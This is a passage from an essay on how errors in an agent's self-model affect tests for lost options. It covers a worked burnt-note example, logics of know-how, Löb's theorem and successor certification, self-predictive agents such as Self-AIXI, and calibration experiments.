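But such data can't decide between possibilism and actualism, because in the professor's case both sides agree on what she can do and what she will do. Whether a test should measure what an agent could do or what it would do depends on the test's purpose. To find out whether an action closed off a choice, it is better to measure what the agent could do. Otherwise an agent could keep any loss from being counted by resolving never to use the option. To choose between plans, the agent also needs to know what it would do, because an option it will neglect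 or misuse may not be worth preserving. An agent can calculate both. If the professor accepts, an outcome worth 10 remains available, but the expected worth is only $10q$.

The answer also depends on who needs the option. The professor may value being free to write the review even if she never does, but the student benefits only if the professor writes it. A test meant to protect the student's prospects therefore has to include a prediction of whether the professor will write it.

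## When the agent is wrong about its own abilities

Professor Procrastinate's best choice depends on how likely she is to write the review, and she may misjudge that. People also misjudge how much they will remember and how far they can walk in half an hour. When an agent applies any test for lost options to its own plans, it relies on a self-model, which is its representation of its own abilities, memory and future choices. Most of the tests' definitions don't mention the self-model.

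### Where each criterion relies on the self-model

Tests of reversibility and strategic ability start from a list of the agent's actions. If the list includes closing a window that is too heavy for the agent, the test may find a way back that doesn't exist. The list may also describe real actions wrongly. *Agential Free Choice* (Fusco 2020) discusses an example by Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan in which John uses an elevator with crossed wiring. The "basement" button takes him to the first floor, and the "1st floor" button takes him to the basement. In one sense John can get to the basement, because one of the buttons would take him there, but if he tries, he will press the wrong one. John's own check correctly finds that the basement is available, but the plan it relies on fails.

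Tests of know-how assume that what the agent "knows" is true. Lespérance and colleagues' model also assumes perfect memory. Economists use the agent's own probability estimates, including how likely it thinks it is to still be able to use an option when it wants to. Empowerment and attainable utility depend on what the agent thinks each action would lead to.

### A bad memory and a burnt note

Leaving the note alone is worth 3. Reading it and then burning it is worth more only if $m$, the agent's chance of remembering the code, exceeds about one third. An agent that believes $m$ is 0.95 expects 4.85 from this plan, so it reads and burns the note. If $m$ is really 0.2, the plan is worth only about 2.6, less than leaving the note alone.

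The agent's estimates of the other measures are further off. It expects to keep about 1.55 bits of empowerment but keeps 1.12 on average. It expects its attainable score for opening the safe to fall by 0.05, but the true fall is 0.8.

An error in $m$ affects the choice only if the estimate and the true value lie on opposite sides of one third. With these payoffs, underconfidence can do more harm than overconfidence. An agent that is sure it will remember but always forgets gets 2 instead of 3, while an agent that has a perfect memory but doesn't trust it gets 3 instead of 5. With higher stakes, overconfidence can do more harm. If the contents of the safe are worth 100, leaving the note is worth 30, and burning it is better only if $m$ exceeds 0.93. An agent that believes $m$ is 0.95 burns the note because it expects to gain 0.5 over leaving it. If $m$ is actually 0.2, burning the note gives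 an expected loss of 22 instead.

An agent that is unsure of $m$ can use its average estimate, because the payoff is linear in $m$. Suppose the contents are worth 10 again, and the agent considers 0.95 and 0.2 equally likely. The average is 0.575, so it burns the note and expects a payoff of about 3.73. If it could find out which value was right before deciding, it would expect $(4.85+3)/2$, or about 3.93, so a test of its memory is worth up to 0.2 to this agent.

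### Small errors in long plans

If a plan has $n$ steps and each succeeds independently with probability $p$, the whole plan succeeds with probability $p^n$. An agent that believes $p$ is 0.99 when it is actually 0.95 expects a ten-step plan to succeed about 90 percent of the time, but the plan succeeds only about 60 percent of the time. The agent overrates itself by four percentage points on each step and by about thirty on the whole plan. With fifty steps, it would expect to succeed 61 percent of the time and would succeed 8 percent of the time.

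Retries remove most of this loss. If the agent notices each failure and can retry each step once, a plan of ten steps that each have a 0.95 chance of success works about 98 percent of the time. But the agent can retry only if the failed attempt didn't use up the option, as it does with the safe, which locks permanently after one wrong code.

### Know-how as a belief the agent can revise

One way to allow for mistakes is to define know-how by what the agent believes and let observations change those beliefs. *Representing Plausible Beliefs about States, Actions, and Processes* (Klassen, 2021) ranks possible situations by how many abnormal features they have, with fewer making a situation more plausible. The agent believes whatever is true in all the most plausible situations that its observations allow. For example, an agent reaches for a coffee cup and believes it has picked the cup up. If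 it then finds its hand empty, it concludes that its grip failed. If the cup isn't on the table either, it concludes that somebody else took it.

It isn't enough to replace "knows" with "believes" in the definition of $Can$, because beliefs can be false. Requiring one true belief isn't enough either. An agent may correctly believe that one strategy works and wrongly believe the same of another, and then follow the wrong one. Klassen therefore requires that every strategy the agent believes in would work. If $B(\sigma)$ means that the agent believes strategy $\sigma$ will achieve the goal, and $W(\sigma)$ means that it would, then

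$$KHow\;:=\;\exists\sigma\,B(\sigma)\;\wedge\;\forall\sigma\,\big(B(\sigma)\rightarrow W(\sigma)\big).$$

A strategy works only if it succeeds whatever the environment does, within the limits of a program that describes the environment's behaviour. This definition agrees with $Can$ if only the agent acts and all its beliefs are true.

Klassen proves that an agent with this kind of know-how always believes it has it, but that an agent without the know-how may believe the same. This avoids the negative introspection that Herzig criticised. It also limits what an agent can learn by checking itself, since believing that one knows how to reach a goal means believing that some strategy works. Only the second half of the definition concerns whether those beliefs match the world, and the agent can't determine that by consulting its beliefs.

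The definition can be too strict as a test for lost options. Suppose the code is 428, but an agent that read the note last week is convinced it is 482 and still has the note in its pocket. The agent believes it could open the safe either by dialling 482 or by rereading the note and dialling what it says. Since dialling 482 would fail, the agent doesn't know how to open the safe by the definition. Burning the note therefore removes no option by this test, even though the agent would have opened the safe if it had reread the note.

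Revision helps only if the evidence arrives in time. In one of Klassen's examples, a restaurant customer believes that ordering lasagna is a way to get lasagna. The waiter's odd greeting then makes the customer doubt the waiter's competence and drop that belief. This happens before the customer orders, so the customer can still leave. An agent that burns the note, however, may not discover until morning that it has forgotten the code.

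### Plans the agent cannot tell apart

An agent may also be unable to distinguish a good plan from a bad one. *Uncertainty-Based Knowing How Logic* (Areces, Fervari and colleagues, 2023) describes a baker who can beat, fold and whip but doesn't realise that these sometimes produce different results. Another baker thinks the order of adding milk and flour makes no difference. A third knows that opening the oven once to check on a cake is fine, but doesn't know that opening it many times is harmful.

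In their logic, each agent's plans fall into sets of plans that the agent can't tell apart. The agent knows how to get from $\psi$ to $\varphi$ if there is a set in which every plan can be completed from every state where $\psi$ holds and ends only in states where $\varphi$ holds. Suppose an agent remembers that the digits of a safe's code are 2, 4 and 8 but not their order. Only one of the six possible orders opens the safe, so the agent doesn't know how to open it. Some plans may be so unfamiliar that the agent never considers them, and these belong to none of its sets.

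This logic drops a rule that holds in Wang's, that an agent who knows how to get from $\psi$ to $\varphi$ and from $\varphi$ to $\chi$ also knows how to get from $\psi$ to $\chi$. The agent may not have worked out how to combine the two plans. A baker could know how to make batter from flour and eggs, and a cake from batter, but not how to make a cake from flour and eggs. For an agent like this, checking each step separately doesn't establish that the whole plan is within its abilities, even if every step is perfectly reliable.

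Model checking also takes only polynomial time in this logic, whereas it is PSPACE-complete in Wang's. But someone has to supply the sets of plans, and an agent may not know which of its plans it confuses. Areces and colleagues point out that the formulas can express that a suitable set exists, but not which plans the agent can distinguish. The logic is therefore better suited to a designer who has studied the agent's mistakes than to an agent checking itself.

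### Abilities with a margin of error

Many abilities are inexact. Fusco imagines a dartboard made of a row of narrow tiles numbered with the integers. The player's margin of error $\delta$ is the greatest possible distance between the tile they aim at and the one they hit. They can hit a target set $T$ if there is a tile to aim at such that every tile within the margin belongs to $T$:

$$\exists i\;\forall j\,\big(|i-j|\le\delta\Rightarrow j\in T\big).$$

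Whether a player can be sure of hitting a target depends on how its tiles are arranged as well as how many there are. A player with a margin of 2 can be sure of hitting a composite number by aiming at 50, because 48, 49, 50, 51 and 52 are all composite. They can also be sure of hitting a positive number by aiming at 3 or above. But they can't be sure of hitting an even number, although half the tiles are even, because that requires a margin of zero.

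This definition allows for clumsiness when testing for lost options. An action forecloses a target if the player had a safe place to aim before the action and has none afterwards. However, the test depends on $\delta$. If the true margin is 3, a player who aims at 50 may hit 47 or 53, which are both prime.

Past results are an uncertain guide to such abilities. Boylan, in *Does Success Entail Ability?*, describes a darts player who never misses the board but regularly hits the bottom half when aiming for the top, and vice versa. The next throw will certainly hit one half or the other, but the player isn't able to hit the top and isn't able to hit the bottom. If a poor player hits the bullseye by luck, people readily agree afterwards that the player was able to hit it on that throw. Boylan accepts this, but denies that a future success shows that the player has the ability now. An agent that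 builds its self-model from a list of past successes can easily miss this distinction and overrate itself.

### Limits on self-prediction

Some limits would remain however carefully an agent studied itself. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that an agent is part of the world it has to model. A fully detailed model of the world would therefore have to include a fully detailed model of the agent, which would be as big as the agent itself. An agent can still have a complete copy of its own program, as some of their examples assume, but it can't in general work out everything the program will do. This limit needn't prevent a check on a particular plan. The agent with the note needs only a reasonable estimate of $m$, not a complete self-model.

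A prediction can also change what it predicts. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a mapmaker who has to draw the final route of a road still under construction. The builders will see the map and deliberately build a different route, so no map can be right. Similarly, nobody can correctly announce the next move of an agent that hears every prediction and does the opposite.

An agent can make its own forecasts wrong without trying to. Suppose an agent that expects to remember a code doesn't rehearse it, and then has a 30 percent chance of remembering. If it expects to forget, it rehearses all evening and has a 90 percent chance. A forecast of 30 percent is therefore too low, because it leads the agent to rehearse, and a forecast of 90 percent is too high, because it leads the agent not to. But the agent can correctly predict its chance of remembering if it rehearses and its chance if it doesn't.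 A planner needs only these conditional predictions to choose to rehearse.

Conditional predictions cause a separate problem for an agent that reasons by proof and knows its own program. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with an agent that can take \$5 or \$10. It searches for proofs about what each choice would bring, takes the \$5 if it can prove that doing so pays more, and otherwise takes the \$10. Suppose the agent found a proof of the statement "if I take the \$5, I get \$5, and if I take the \$10, I get nothing". It would then take the \$5, which would make the statement true. The first half would be true because the agent would get \$5, and the second because in logic a conditional with a false condition is always true.

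This is enough for a proof to exist because of Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955. Any sufficiently strong proof system that can prove "if there is a proof of $P$, then $P$ is true" can also prove $P$. An agent that searches for long enough therefore finds the proof and takes the \$5. An agent that checked its options in this way could likewise "prove" that an action it won't take would ruin everything.

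Adding some uncertainty often doesn't help. In another of their examples, an agent is almost certain that it will take the left path. It believes it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits and made it insane, so it concludes that going right would be disastrous. If that reasoning makes it go left every time, it never learns what a healthy agent would find on the right.

### Certifying a successor

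Löb's theorem also affects agents that change their own programs. Suppose an agent takes an action only if its proof system $T$ proves that the action is safe, and it wants to replace itself with a more capable successor that follows the same rule using $T$. To show that the successor will act safely, the agent would have to prove that whatever $T$ proves safe really is safe. But as *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains, a proof system can prove that its proof of a statement would be reliable only if it can already prove the statement. The agent can therefore do this only for actions it can already prove safe.

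An agent that updates its software would face a problem if it wanted a proof that its future self will preserve every option it should. It would have to examine all of that successor's actions in advance, and then it would hardly need a more capable successor. It could instead certify a successor that uses a weaker proof system, but each later successor would need a weaker one still. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) attributes the analysis of such chains to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, who called the problem the Löbian obstacle.

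*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the obstacle extends to several standard logics of knowledge and belief, including ones with negative introspection, which become inconsistent if agents can form sentences that refer to themselves. It proposes two logics that avoid this. The definition of $Can$ doesn't need such sentences, so an agent that uses it only to reason about doors and safes avoids the problem. The risk arises when the agent reasons about whether its own reasoning is sound.

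Two approaches partly avoid this obstacle. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests restricting which parts of its own program a machine may rewrite. Alternatively, the agent can accept good statistical evidence that its successor is reliable. It may lose less this way than it seems. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* notes that an agent's proofs about the world rest on assumed probabilities, including the probability that its memory is reliable, so they are no more trustworthy than statistical calculations. In the burnt note example, a flawless proof that "read, burn, then dial" opens the safe is only as reliable as the estimate of $m$ it uses.

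Even with a way round the obstacle, an agent can't ensure that it keeps a good property by considering that property alone. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski studies when an agent's properties survive its own modifications. He argues that showing that one survives usually requires an argument about the agent's whole design, and every property used in that argument has to survive too. For example, a successor that still wants to keep its options open but has become worse at predicting itself may burn the note. *Tiling Without Omniscience*, an unsigned research note, gives a more hopeful result for one such argument, in which an error in predicting the agent's later choices carries over to the conclusion without growing. The error still has to shrink towards zero as the agent learns, or it remains a permanent obstacle.

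### Agents that predict themselves

Some theorists have designed agents that learn to predict their own actions. The starting point is AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight and plans by searching through every possible course of action. No real computer could run it. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, replace most of the planning with self-prediction. Their agent, Self-AIXI, has one set of weighted hypotheses about its environment, $\xi$, and another about its own strategy, $\zeta$. After a history $h$ it chooses

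$$\pi_S(h)=\arg\max_a Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a),$$

where $Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$ is the score it expects if it takes action $a$ now and afterwards behaves as it predicts it will. Like the sophisticated professor, it chooses the best act for today in light of what it expects to do later. It then adds the chosen action to its record and improves its prediction of itself.

Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected score approaches AIXI's over time. The proof assumes that the agent's hypotheses include the true environment and its own strategy. It also assumes that a different action wouldn't, on average, leave the agent much further from its best possible score than the one it takes. They conjecture that this last assumption holds except in unusual cases. In experiments with simplified versions, Self-AIXI did better than AIXI in three environments and equally well in the other two.

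They also use a bound on how much harm an inaccurate self-model can do. If scores range from 0 to 1, the agent's estimate of its score is wrong by at most the greatest difference between the predicted and true probabilities of any event. This bound is useful when the self-model is nearly right about whole histories. Being nearly right about each step isn't enough. In the ten-step plan, for example, the predicted and true chances of success differ by 0.3.

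Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, go further by removing the division between agent and environment. Each agent has hypotheses about whole universes that contain it, and predicts both its observations and its own actions. It can then learn something about similar agents from what it learns about itself. For example, an agent that plays against an exact copy of itself can expect the copy to cooperate if it cooperates itself.

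The central assumption, called the "grain of truth", is that the agent gives the true universe a nonzero probability from the start. This is hard to arrange when agents predict one another. If we add one agent's strategy to another's hypotheses, the other agent's best strategy may change, and the first agent may not have considered the new one. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a prediction method exists that avoids this endless regress. It covers all computable universes and those whose inhabitants use the same method. Given a grain of truth, the agent's predictions converge to the truth, and its total prediction error has an upper bound proportional to $\log(1/w)$, where $w$ is the probability it first gave to the true universe. If $w$ falls from one in a million to one in a trillion, the bound only doubles.

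These results show that accurate self-prediction is possible in principle, despite the paradoxes, but they offer little protection against a single irreversible mistake. Convergence takes experience, and an agent can burn its only note before it has enough. The predictions also converge along the agent's actual history, which gives no general guarantee that they are accurate for actions it never tries. This is a serious gap for a test of lost options, because many options worth keeping are ones the agent has never used.

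### Spare routes and safety margins

Engineers guard against unreliable parts by adding spares, and an agent could similarly keep more than one route to a goal. If each route fails with probability 0.1 and the failures are independent, two routes both fail with probability 0.01.

However, an error in the self-model can affect every route at once. Suppose the agent reads the note, hides a copy of the code and burns the original. If the copy's hiding place is hard to remember too, a bad memory may cost it both the code and the copy. Let $c$ be the probability that a common cause blocks every route, and let $q$ be the probability that a given route fails when it doesn't. With $k$ routes, the chance of losing the option is

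$$c+(1-c)\,q^k.$$

If $c$ is 0.05 and $q$ is 0.1, the chance is 14.5 percent with one route, about 6 percent with two and 5.1 percent with three. Adding more routes can't bring it below 5 percent. A route that doesn't depend on the agent's memory would be better, such as a neighbour who keeps the copy and brings it round in the morning.

When steps share causes of failure, a plan that needs all of them is more likely to succeed than if they failed independently. If ten steps each have a 95 percent chance of success and always succeed or fail together, the plan works 95 percent of the time instead of about 60 percent. An agent that treats all failures as independent may therefore be too pessimistic about long plans. It may also be too optimistic about its spare routes, since they can fail together.

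Safety margins also protect an agent only from modest errors about its abilities. A cautious agent might burn the note only if it believes that $m$ is above 0.6, rather than above one third. This stops an agent that estimates 0.5 when the truth is 0.3, but an agent that estimates 0.95 when the truth is 0.2 will burn the note under either threshold. If the agent calculates its margins from the same faulty self-model, it makes them too small everywhere. A darts player who thinks they need a margin of 1 when they need 3 will aim too close to the edge of every target.

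### How much error a criterion can bear

A test's tolerance is how far the agent's estimate can be from the truth before the test gives the wrong answer. It depends on the stakes as well as on the criterion. An agent that believes $m$ is 0.95 and compares expected payoffs can be too optimistic by about 0.62 and still be right to burn the note. If the contents of the safe are worth 100, that margin shrinks to less than 0.02. A strict test of know-how has no tolerance for an agent that believes its memory is perfect, since the test's answer changes as soon as $m$ is below 1.

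Experiments could test whether real agents stay within these limits. Researchers could ask an agent to estimate its chance of completing each of many plans, let it try them, and compare the estimates with the results. Short tests reveal little, because an agent that succeeds 95 percent of the time at each step still has about a 60 percent chance of completing ten steps without a failure. Ruling out a success rate of 95 percent or lower at the usual 5 percent significance level takes 59 successes in a row, and ruling out 99 percent or lower takes about 300.

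Six complete ten-step plans provide about as much evidence as 59 separate steps, and they also test whether the agent can combine the steps. The experiments should include goals with several routes, to measure how often the routes fail together. For acts that can't be undone, the agent could rehearse on something harmless, for example by memorising the code of an empty safe and trying to open it the next day.

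The most useful measurement would be how much the gap between an agent's predicted and actual results varies from task to task. If an agent is always overconfident by about the same amount, it can correct its estimates and keep using its own checks. If the gap varies unpredictably, no fixed correction will be enough, and the agent will need safeguards that don't depend on its estimates of its own abilities.
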